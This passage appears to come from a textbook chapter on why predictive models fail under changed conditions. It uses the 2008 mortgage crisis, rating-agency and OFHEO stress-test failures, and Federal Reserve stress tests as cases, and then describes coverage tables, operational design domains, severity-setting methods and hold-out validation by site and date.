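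Coval and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it did. In every pool, a junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche the next 6%, and a senior tranche the rest. Each middle tranche had a 2.07% chance of taking a loss, which earned it a rating of BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The researchers then pooled all 40 middle tranches and divided the combined pool the same way. The middle and senior tranches of the combined pool both qualified for AAA.

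Those second-round ratings were fragile. When the bonds' default rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, the second-round middle tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10% it lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of theirs. Raising the default correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the second-round middle tranche's expected payoff by 25%. (The 0.20 is not comparable with the ρ above. Although Coval and colleagues call it a default correlation, the failure rates they report match the one-factor model with ρ = 0.04, the square of 0.20.)

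The simulation understated the risk by treating defaults in different pools as independent. In the one-factor model, a tranche of a very large pool fails exactly when M drops below some threshold. If two such pools depend on M in the same way, their matching tranches always fail together, because pooling has averaged out the borrowers' separate luck. Slicing the tranches again then achieves nothing, as with the perfectly correlated bonds. Real mortgage pools differ in region and age, so their tranches would not always fail together, but their failures should be far more correlated than those of individual loans. Coval and colleagues note that pooling replaces risks specific to one borrower with risks common to the whole economy.

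By 2006 these repackaged securities were a large business. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, CDOs backed by other structured products grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 later fell below investment grade.

### The popular story and the rating agencies

In the best-known account, the magazine article *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), Wall Street adopted Li's formula because it reduced a hard problem to one correlation number. According to Salmon, users derived that number from the prices of credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts against a borrower's default. The swaps had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout that time, so the correlations came out very low. When house prices fell nationally, correlations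 jumped and the AAA securities collapsed.

Learning a parameter from unrepresentative data does not fully explain the crisis. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) drew on documents and 114 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis, and found that the ruinous losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities. These losses included $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. The banks' derivatives desks, which used the sophisticated versions of Li's model, had large but not fatal losses, around a billion dollars in one interviewee's example. Many investors in the mortgage CDOs, and even some of the firms that put them together, did no correlation analysis of their own and relied on the agencies' ratings.

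The agencies had very little data on how mortgage securities would default together, so they relied largely on judgement. In November 2001 Standard & Poor's introduced a rating program, CDO Evaluator, that assumed a correlation of 0.3 between asset-backed securities of the same type, such as those based on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The agency had carried this figure over from its assumption for companies in the same industry, rather than estimating it from swap prices in a boom, and it was probably too low for tranches that depended on the same housing market. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the program used the older method of simulating defaults over a single period, and Standard & Poor's did not adopt a version with Li's survival times until December 2005.

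Salmon's point about boom years applies better to another input, the chance p that each mortgage security would default. The agencies estimated it from historical records that began in the 1990s and contained nearly continuous price rises and one mild recession. Based on the table above, if analysts put p at 5% when it was really 15%, a tranche that fails when 20% of the pool defaults would be about six times as risky as they thought, even if their ρ of 0.3 was right. If p was right but ρ was really 0.6, the tranche would be less than twice as risky as they thought. These values are illustrative, not estimates for real securities, and an agency could easily have had both inputs wrong.

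The agencies' division of work made such errors harder to catch. One group rated the mortgage securities, and a separate group rated the CDOs built from them, using nearly the same method as for pools of corporate debt. Any mistake in the first group's ratings became an input to the second group's model.

Bankers also searched for weaknesses in the ratings. Since anyone could download the agencies' programs, a bank could check a proposed CDO before submitting it. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large enough AAA tranches. Securities with high yields for their rating tend to be those investors consider riskier than the rating implies. The CDOs that reached the market were therefore not a random sample of possible CDOs, and a model that was right on average across all possible CDOs could still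 have been badly wrong about the ones banks chose to build.

### Why banks kept a model they distrusted

Most of the modellers on the derivatives desks knew that the Gaussian copula had flaws. Before the crisis, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight of them, and five gave an opinion of it. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to the model. The fifth came closest to defending it but accepted that it underestimates how often extreme events occur.

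All five mentioned a flaw that had shown up in market prices. The model treats correlation as a property of the pool, so one value should explain the prices of all its tranches, but it never did. To match the market, modellers had to use a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. Once they allowed the value to vary, the model reproduced market prices exactly, but this was weak evidence that it was right, because they had chosen the values to produce the match. The prices also came from traders who mostly used the same model. One interviewee called it self-fulfilling, because the model predicted tomorrow's prices well as a result of everybody else using it to set them.

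The banks' procedures gave traders a reason to keep using the market-standard model. A CDO contract typically ran for five to ten years, but traders wanted to count the expected profit immediately because their bonuses depended on that year's results. Accountants and auditors would accept this only if the estimate of the contract's value was credible and the trader had offset the contract's risks with other trades. They judged both using the standard model, as did the bank's risk controllers. A trader with a better model would have made offsetting trades that looked wrong to the controllers, and could have lost money for years while other traders kept setting prices with the standard one.

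Outside checks also rewarded banks for agreeing with each other. Each month a data service called Totem sent trading desks hypothetical CDOs to price and returned the other desks' anonymous answers. A bank's accountants could then see whether its prices were close to the average. This comparison can catch a trader who inflates values, but not an error that all the banks share. J.P. Morgan's own modellers had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for internal valuations only about a year later, because everyone else had.

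The model had also failed publicly in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. Hedge funds rushed to close similar trades, which moved tranche prices so far that on some days no correlation value could reproduce them. Several funds and some banks lost heavily, but the failure was temporary and practice hardly changed. When the same failure occurred more often from 2007, modellers changed an assumption about how much lenders recover after a default and kept the rest of the model, although alternatives existed by then. MacKenzie and Spears attribute the model's survival mainly to the difficulty of replacing something that traders, accountants and risk controllers all used to deal with one another.

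### What a test in 2005 would have shown

Gerardi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and three Federal Reserve colleagues tried to reconstruct what a careful analyst could have known before the fall. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth of foreclosures into two parts. (A foreclosure is a lender's seizure of a home after the borrower stops paying.) If f is foreclosures, p is now house prices and t is time, then

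df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

An analyst could have misjudged df/dp, the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices, or dp/dt, the path of those prices. A model of borrowers can help only with the sensitivity.

The sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices was hard to estimate from boom-year data. A borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. If it is worth less, a sale doesn't clear the debt and foreclosure becomes much more likely. The relation between prices and foreclosures therefore changes sharply near the point where the house is worth as much as the loan, and records from years of rising prices contain hardly any borrowers who owe more than their house is worth.

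Gerardi and colleagues fitted a type of model standard in the industry to subprime loans from 2000 to 2004. They then used it to forecast defaults, given the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and other economic conditions. It predicted that 7.9% of loans made in 2004 would default within 36 months, and 9.3% of those made in 2005. This 18% increase was in the right direction but far smaller than the real one, since the model predicted too many defaults for the 2004 loans and too few for the 2005 loans. It also predicted that fewer borrowers would repay early, which leaves more loans that could default later. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that such models should have shown a significant rise in losses.

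House prices in Massachusetts fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. The state's property registers recorded sales and foreclosures from 1990 onwards, so they covered part of the fall. Unlike the industry's data, they allowed researchers to follow owners from one loan to the next when they refinanced. Gerardi and colleagues fitted the same model to two periods and compared its forecasts with what happened to people who bought homes with subprime loans.

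| Purchases used to fit the model | Price fall in the data? | Share of actual foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share predicted, 2005 buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2004 | Yes | A little over half | About one-third |
| 2000–2004 | No | Almost 85% | About 63% |

The model whose data included an earlier fall in house prices made worse forecasts. Few people bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, so the longer record covered a price fall but mostly with other kinds of borrowers. Using that record, the model estimated that subprime buyers' risk of foreclosure was 3.4 times that of other buyers, compared with about 5.5 times using the shorter record and 7.3 times once the data ran to the end of 2007. The researchers suggest in their conclusion that records of this kind would have made forecasts significantly more precise, but adding the earlier fall made the forecasts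 worse in their own comparison.

Some luck in the choice of mathematical form also helped the model fitted only to boom data. That data had practically no cases of homes worth less than the debt, so the model extended a curve from homes worth more. The curve had about the right shape, which the researchers note a linear model could not have produced. Before the crash, nobody could have confirmed from the boom data alone that a curve was a better choice than a line.

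Some analysts at the time got closer with simpler methods. In April 2006 one bank compared cities in which prices had risen by different amounts since borrowers took out their loans. Borrowers were behind on payments on 20% of the loans in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6%, and on 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 87%. Gerardi and colleagues later extended the bank's fitted relation between price changes and late payments to a 20% fall in prices, roughly what happened by May 2008. The result implied that 35% of loans would be behind on payments, and the actual figure for a comparable set of securities was 37%. They knew how far prices had fallen when they did this calculation, but the differences between cities were available in 2006.

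In August 2005, analysts at another bank estimated the losses directly, using five paths for house prices. In the one they called a "meltdown", prices fell 5% a year for three years and then rose 5% a year. They calculated that a typical pool of 2005 loans would then lose 17.1% of its value. Prices did slightly worse than the meltdown, and estimates from 2008 put the eventual losses on comparable deals at 17% to 22%. But the analysts had given the meltdown a probability of only 5% and did not discuss its consequences.

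Even a 5% probability for the meltdown scenario should have caused alarm about the ratings. Over ten years, 0.19% of AAA bonds and 3.74% of BBB bonds default, according to the historical record that Fitch used and that Coval and colleagues reproduce. A tranche that fails in a scenario with a 5% probability is riskier than either kind of bond, even if it is safe in the other four scenarios. Gerardi and colleagues note that the report's tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades in the meltdown, even among highly rated securities.

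In September 2005, Standard & Poor's tested a harsher fall, assuming that prices would drop 30% over two years for half the loans and 10% for the rest, without a recession. Its model gave total losses of 5.82% and no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade tranches. A bank that ran the same scenario got losses more than twice as high and said publicly that the agency greatly understated the risk. The assumed price fall was severe enough, but the model underestimated how borrowers would respond to it, so the test falsely reassured the agency.

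The bank that disputed the result had been more careful about its own model in June 2005, when its analysts declined to project losses for price growth below 2.5%, explaining that the model's data contained no meaningful price falls. By December they were projecting losses for the 30% scenario. They were still bullish about the securities because they thought a national fall unlikely, noting that annual price growth had not been negative since at least 1992. Gerardi and colleagues conclude that analysts, except those at Standard & Poor's, mostly understood what a large fall would do but thought it wouldn't happen.

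### When lenders change how they lend

Another explanation for the models' failure doesn't depend on falling prices. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that securitisation changed which borrowers got loans, so that borrowers with the same recorded details were riskier than before.

A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to check things that aren't in the data, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit scores and 10 of them would default. A careful lender rejects 8 of those 10, so 2 of its 92 loans (2.2%) default. A lender that plans to sell the loans gains little from the checks, because investors see only the recorded details and pay the same price either way. It lends to all 100, and 10% default. A model fitted to the careful lender's loans would predict 2.2% for both lenders. Economists know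 this case of concept shift as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a relation fitted to past behaviour can break down when people's incentives change.

The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues first looked at interest rates for signs that lenders were checking less. A borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This is consistent with lenders having stopped using private knowledge about borrowers, though better credit scoring could also have contributed.

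They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults every year from 2001 to 2006, and the gap grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. For loans made in 2006, the gap was 25.5 points. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the 2006 gap to 15.1 points.

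Two further results support their explanation. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for borrowers who had given little proof of income or assets, for whom a lender's private checks should matter most. When the researchers used the same method within the early period, to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. The model's predictions were therefore still accurate on average in a new year, as long as lenders behaved as before.

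Falling house prices can't explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because the national price index did not show a two-year fall until August 2007. For later loans, about half of the prediction error remained even after the researchers added the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known.

Gerardi and colleagues found that changes in the recorded features of loans, such as larger debts relative to home values, were too small to explain the rise in defaults. Even the worst combination they tried accounted for only about half the actual default rate on a typical loan. This seems to conflict with Rajan and colleagues' argument but has little bearing on it, because that argument concerns what lenders stopped checking and never recorded. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that their models' remaining errors could come from an unseen decline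 in lending standards or from a poor model of how foreclosures respond to prices. They wrote in December 2008 that no research had separated the two.

Rajan and colleagues' remaining half is not conclusive either. They measured price changes by state, which hides falls in particular towns, and they had to estimate the effect of prices mostly from years when prices rose. If their model missed how sharply that effect changes once a house is worth less than the debt, they would have attributed too many defaults to changed lending. Some of the recorded details were probably also wrong. Gerardi and colleagues found that loans recorded at exactly 80% of a home's value defaulted more often than loans just above or below that figure, which suggests that many of those borrowers had a second loan missing from the data.

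For loans made in 2004, Gerardi and colleagues' model predicted too many defaults and Rajan and colleagues' predicted too few. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models used different definitions of default and different training years, and only Gerardi and colleagues' model included house prices from the start. A cleaner comparison would need loans with the same recorded details, from the same towns and months, that differed only in whether the lender expected to keep them. Rajan and colleagues had no data on how much each lender securitised.

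The explanations would have called for different tests in 2005. To check whether a model would fail when house prices fell, an analyst would have had to simulate a fall or use data from one in another place and time. The change in lending could already be detected in ordinary data. By the end of 2003, anyone with Rajan and colleagues' records could have fitted a model to loans from before 2001, tested it against two years of results for the 2001 loans, and found that it predicted too few defaults while house prices were still rising.

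## Choosing which conditions to test and how severe to make them

The bank analysts of 2005 knew to worry about a fall in house prices. Developers of other models often have no such obvious condition to test, so they begin by writing down where people will use the model, from what date, on which cases, and for what decision. They then list what could differ from the training data and check how much of each condition the data contain.

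Seven kinds of difference account for most of the failures described so far. The first three are place, period and population. The fourth is the instrument, which is whatever produces the input, such as a scanner or a credit-scoring method. The fifth is policy, meaning the rules that decide which cases reach the model and how people record them, as when lenders stopped checking borrowers' jobs. The sixth is how people react to the model, as when bankers searched for pools that the rating programs overrated. The last is extremes, where a familiar quantity goes beyond its usual range.

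### A coverage table

Suppose a company has trained a model to detect pneumonia using 60,000 chest X-rays taken over five years at two city hospitals, 3,100 of which show pneumonia. The company wants to sell the model to a group of rural hospitals, where emergency doctors will use it to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. The table counts only the pneumonia cases because missing one is the worst mistake here.

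| Factor | Condition in use | Pneumonia cases in the data | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Rural hospitals | 0 | Absent |
| Period | A year with ordinary flu | 2,400, over four years | Covered |
| Instrument | Portable scanner, maker A | 800, from both hospitals | Covered |
| Instrument | Portable scanner, maker B | 0 | Absent |
| Population | Patients over 80 | 900, from both hospitals | Covered |
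| Population | Children | 6 | Thin |
| Policy | An X-ray for everyone with a fever | 0 | Absent |
| Reactions | Doctors who have seen the model's ranking | 0 | Absent |
| Extremes | A year with severe flu | 700, all from one year | Thin |

In this table, "covered" means at least 185 pneumonia cases from more than one hospital or year. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 independent cases give a margin of error of ten percentage points on the share of pneumonia cases that the model catches. With six children the margin is about 55 points, so a test on them would be nearly worthless. The 700 cases from the severe flu year share one virus and one overworked staff, so they amount to only one observation of a severe year, just as a million loans from one boom amount to only one observation of the economy.

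The policy row is there because the city doctors ordered an X-ray when they suspected a chest problem, while the rural group X-rays everybody with a fever. The rural X-rays would therefore include more healthy lungs and more mild cases than the training data. The row on reactions is harder to fill because no data from before the model's release can include doctors' reactions to its ranking. Once doctors see the ranking, they may read low-ranked X-rays less carefully, and any pneumonia they miss will be recorded as a healthy case.

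A table that counts cases for one factor at a time can hide a missing combination. The data might include many patients over 80 and many portable scans, but hardly any portable scans of patients over 80. Seven factors with three settings each make 2,187 combinations, too many to check one by one, but only 189 pairs of settings, so a developer can at least count the cases for every pair. Developers can only count cases by factors that somebody recorded, however. In the pneumonia study described earlier, the researchers learned that two departments used different makes of scanner only after a network had distinguished their images. Developers should therefore ask the people who collect the data what varies, as well as checking the database columns.

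A condition marked absent from the training data may be harmless, so the company has to rank the gaps by how often each condition will occur and how much damage a failure would do. Every patient in the new group will come from a rural hospital, so the lack of rural data comes first. If the hospitals see few children, it may be cheaper to exclude children from the model's permitted use than to collect enough of their X-rays.

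### Operating domains for self-driving cars

Self-driving companies write down such exclusions in an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. A domain can limit the area, type of road, speed, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

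ISO 34503, a standard from 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own movement). Testers can divide a domain into these categories and count the test cases in each, much as in the coverage table.

A car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, and then either hand control to the driver or bring itself to a safe stop. Its limits therefore have to be measurable by the car. "No heavy rain" is too vague to test, but "no more than 5 mm of rain an hour" is testable if the car can estimate rainfall. Developers need to test conditions on both sides of each limit, and conditions that cross it suddenly, as when a car leaves a tunnel and enters a storm.

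Unexpected things can happen even in a narrow domain, such as a mattress falling off a truck on a dry motorway at noon. Excluding a condition also works only if people can stop relying on the model when that condition arises. A hospital can send every child's X-ray straight to a radiologist, but a company that has guaranteed a 30-year mortgage can't withdraw the guarantee when house prices fall. The company has to plan for that possibility, so it must decide how large a fall to test.

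### Four ways to set severity

The worst event on record is the easiest choice to defend, because nobody can call it impossible and the record shows how different quantities moved together, such as how far unemployment rose while house prices fell. But records are often short. If years are independent and the underlying conditions aren't changing, the worst of m + n years is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that the next n years will include a year worse than any of the past m is n/(m + n). With 30 years of records, the chance of a new worst year within the next ten is 25%. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) points out that the fall in American house prices after 2006 had no precedent in the national indexes. A test based on the worst national fall on record would therefore have been too mild.

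Testers can instead borrow an event from another region or era. Its sequence and timing are still real, and it can be worse than anything in the local record. A 1992 law required this for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American home loans. Their regulator had to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. It picked loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma.

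The choice of region largely determines how hard such a test is. Massachusetts, where prices fell steeply around 1990, had too few people to qualify on its own. A regional slump may also be a poor guide to a national one, because people who lose their jobs can move to a state that is doing well, and a national lender can cover its regional losses with profits from elsewhere.

Multiplying past values can also go beyond the record, and it needs no data from other regions. The 1992 law used a version of this for interest rates. In the test's high-rate scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose to six percentage points above its average over the previous nine months or to 160% of its three-year average, whichever was higher. The yield was capped at 175% of the nine-month average. If both averages were 5%, the two rules gave 11% and 8%, and the cap reduced the 11% to 8.75%.

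Multiples work badly when the starting value is low. In the last nine months of 2021 the ten-year yield averaged about 1.5%, so the same cap would have allowed a rise to only about 2.6%. The yield passed 4% in October 2022. If house prices never fall in the record, no multiplier can produce a fall. A large multiplier can also produce combinations of values that couldn't happen, and the choice between a multiplier of 1.5 and one of 3 is often arbitrary.

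Reverse stress testing starts from an unacceptable loss and works back to what could cause it. Testers look for the most probable scenario s for which loss(s) ≥ L, where L is the loss that would ruin the firm. Britain's financial regulator began requiring banks to do this in 2010. If a lender's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) equals 8% of its loans, and it loses 40% of the value of each loan that defaults, it is ruined when 20% of the loans default. In the one-factor model behind the 2008 ratings, with a long-run default rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, this happens when the economy M is at −1.72 or below, which has a probability of 4.3%. The lender then has to work out which combinations of falls in house prices and employment would amount to an M of −1.72, and there will usually be several.

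This approach can uncover dangers that aren't in anybody's records, and it doesn't require agreement on how likely they are. It would have helped the analysts who gave their "meltdown" scenario a 5% probability but didn't discuss its consequences, because they would have had to start from those consequences. But the answer depends on the model under test, and a model that underestimates defaults will also underestimate the probability of ruin. If the true default rate in the example were 15%, an M of −0.61 would be enough to ruin the lender, and the probability of ruin would be 27%.

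A reverse test is most useful alongside one of the other methods. For example, if it shows that a 12% fall in house prices would ruin a lender, and prices in a nearby region have fallen 20%, the lender has a problem however unlikely its analysts think another such fall is.

### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans in June 2008. A 1992 law created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to use a stress test to set part of the capital they had to hold. OFHEO spent almost a decade developing the test, which came into force in the third quarter of 2002. That year, in a paper published by Fannie Mae, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

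Both companies passed comfortably. OFHEO (2002) reported that in March 2002 Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion of capital against a requirement of $20.2 billion, and Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion against $5.7 billion. They continued to report more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had barely met the requirement in 2003. On September 6, 2008, the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

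Each quarter, OFHEO put the companies' current loans through a statistical model that predicted how many borrowers would default or repay early over the next ten years. House prices in the test followed the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. OFHEO ran the test once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones. The companies needed enough capital to survive the worse of the two, plus 30% to cover management and operational failures.

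Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They didn't have the companies' records, so they used a commercial dataset that identified the loans the companies held or guaranteed.

OFHEO fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates to separate its errors from those of the scenario. For both 2007 and 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, or four to five times the forecast.

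The researchers then refitted the model every quarter to the previous seven years of data, which cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. The relation between debt and default had grown stronger. In data from before 2000, borrowers whose loan exceeded 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

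A third version added credit scores, proof of income, unemployment and county-level house prices. It predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 onwards. Most of the improvement came from unemployment and county-level house prices. Credit scores and proof of income made little difference, although lenders had come to rely on credit scores since OFHEO built its model.

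The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell 11% from peak to trough in the test, but almost 18% in reality by OFHEO's own index and more by some others. Prices in the test also rose 2% over the first ten quarters before falling. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so many of the newest loans would have passed their riskiest age before prices began to fall.

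Frame and colleagues estimated the losses on the mortgages under each version of the test, subtracted the companies' income from fees, and compared the result with the legal minimum capital for guaranteed loans, which was 0.45% of the loans' value. The table shows when each version would have given a warning, meaning that its estimate of net losses would have passed that minimum.

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual house prices after 2006 |
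| --- | --- | --- |
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Refitted, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The original test would have given a warning in the same quarter that the government took over the companies. Either refitting the model or using the harsher prices alone would have given the warning three quarters earlier, when house prices were already falling. With both changes and the added variables, it would have come about two years before the takeover. The paper's introduction dates this last warning to the end of 2006, slightly later than its detailed results do. OFHEO could have refitted the model at the time and, although it could not have known the actual path of prices, it could have chosen one just as harsh.

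The estimated losses also depended on the model. With OFHEO's own house prices, estimated losses at the time of the takeover were 0.51% of the loans' value in the original model, 1.7% in the refitted one and about 3.7% with the added variables.

Even the best version of the test had a serious gap, because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in early 2006 could not have included most of them, however harsh its scenario. Taken literally, the reconstruction implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

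OFHEO had considered this problem. To include new lending, it would have had to guess how many loans the companies would make during a slump, of what kind and to whom. GAO's *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002) advised against including it, and Frame and colleagues quote GAO's view that such assumptions are "inherently speculative". But leaving out new loans assumed that the companies would make none, which was wrong for companies that kept lending. Testers could have tried several guesses and checked how much the result depended on them.

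The law also made the model hard to change. It required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anybody with the data to repeat it, and to invite public comment on the rules. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, so any real improvement required another round of rule-making. The companies also had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. Publication also let the companies see which risks the model missed and take more of them. Frame and colleagues think these pressures discouraged updates, but can't show how much each one mattered.

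### The cost of a harsher scenario

Frame and colleagues think the mild scenario helps to explain why the companies failed despite the test, but the fact that prices fell further than it assumed doesn't by itself show them that the test was badly designed. A regulator could always choose a scenario so extreme that no company that passed would ever fail, but the cost might exceed the benefit. Frame and colleagues are more critical of the ten quarters of rising prices.

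A harsher scenario is costly because it makes companies hold more capital. A company with $1 trillion of guaranteed loans has to find another $10 billion for each percentage point added to its capital requirement. It can sell shares, charge borrowers more or guarantee fewer loans, and building up capital this way is cheaper before a slump than during one. Frame and colleagues expect that if OFHEO had discovered the shortfall in 2006 and enforced its rules, the companies would have had to take some of these steps very quickly, and the resulting shortage of credit might have made the crisis worse.

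The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tries to allow for this in its annual stress test of large banks. It models its severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, choosing a path for unemployment first and then paths for output and other quantities that fit it (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). Unemployment rises to at least 10%, so the assumed increase is larger when the economy is doing well. Unemployment rose by 5.9 points from 4.1% in the 2025 test, and by 5.5 points from 4.5% in the 2026 test.

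The scenario is also far harsher than OFHEO's in other respects. In the 2026 test, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculated that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion. Their main capital ratio, which compares shareholders' capital with risk-weighted assets, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still well above the 4.5% minimum.

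The size of that fall normally determines how much extra capital a bank must hold. This extra capital, called the stress capital buffer, equals the largest fall in the bank's ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If dividends come to 0.7% of those assets, a fall of 2.8 points gives a buffer of 3.5%. A fall of 1.6 points gives only 2.3%, so the 2.5% minimum applies. A small change in the scenario or the model can therefore change a large bank's required capital by billions of dollars.

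Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on September 30, 2026 to seek public comment on the stress test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028. If a bank's results in three successive tests are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its averaged result changes by (x₃ − x₁)/2, from (x₁ + x₂)/2 to (x₂ + x₃)/2. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging halves the typical change, but when risk is rising steadily, the average lags half a year behind the latest test.

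The Federal Reserve argues that publishing more about its models will help banks plan their capital and lend more. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that banks would learn "exactly how to game the tests" (quoted in Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Proposal to Enhance the Transparency*, 2025). Barr, a member of the board, warned in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the comment process would make the tests stagnate. OFHEO's experience supports both concerns, but the new rules provide for annual publication and for changes to the models, whereas OFHEO never refitted its own. The Federal Reserve has already delayed some changes, leaving its models largely unchanged for the 2026 test while the public commented on them and freezing the banks' buffers until 2027.

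The scenario also leaves out a recession in which interest rates stay high, as in late 1982, when American unemployment and the ten-year yield were both above 10%. In the 2026 version the ten-year yield falls by 1.8 points to 2.3%. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the test therefore includes the extra income that banks earn from high rates but not the full losses on their bonds and other fixed-rate assets. The projected fall in the capital ratio shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, which the paper attributes to higher projected revenue rather than lower losses. The Federal Reserve's report also shows that interest income helped the banks in 2026, but that higher rates reduced their projected gains on some securities.

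## Holding out whole places, periods and extremes

A developer with data from several hospitals can test how a model performs at an unfamiliar hospital before selling it. They train the model without one hospital's cases, then test it on those cases. The same method works for periods and extremes. It can expose failures that a random split hides, because a random split puts cases from every hospital and year in both the training and test sets. It can't test a model on conditions missing from the data, such as the rural hospitals in the coverage table above.

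### Leaving out one site at a time

Suppose the company with the pneumonia model had data from ten hospitals. It could set hospital 1 aside, train on the other nine, measure accuracy at hospital 1, and then repeat this for hospitals 2 to 10. If the company needs to tune any settings, it should use cases from a separate hospital, because tuning on the training hospitals favours settings that suit them. Each round would then use eight hospitals for training, one for tuning and one for testing. The company will probably train the model it sells on all ten hospitals, so the ten scores measure its training procedure rather than that exact model.

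Ten hospitals give about ten observations of how well the model transfers, however many patients they have. Suppose accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and the company tests n patients at each of k hospitals. The variance of the average score is then about

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where σ² is the variance of a single patient's right-or-wrong result. If average accuracy is 85%, σ² is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With τ at 5 percentage points, ten hospitals and 1,000 patients at each, the standard error of the average is 1.62 points. Fewer than 500 independent patients would give the same precision. Testing 100,000 patients at each hospital would lower the standard error only to 1.58 points, but testing 1,000 patients at each of 40 hospitals would halve it.

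A hospital thinking of buying the model cares more about the accuracy it will get than about the average. If accuracies follow a normal distribution and the company estimates their spread from the ten scores, the 95% range for an eleventh hospital runs from about 73% to 97%. A rougher rule, which doesn't need a normal distribution, is that an eleventh hospital of the same kind has a 1 in 11 chance of a lower accuracy than all ten. Both calculations are slightly optimistic because the ten rounds share most of their training data. Neither applies to a rural hospital if all ten are in cities.

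### Splitting by date and by severity

To test a model on a new period, developers choose a cut-off date, train on earlier cases and test on later ones. They can repeat this with later cut-offs. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* to test a Google DeepMind model of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). They made all their design choices using 2022 as the tuning year. For each test year from 2023 to 2025, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year.

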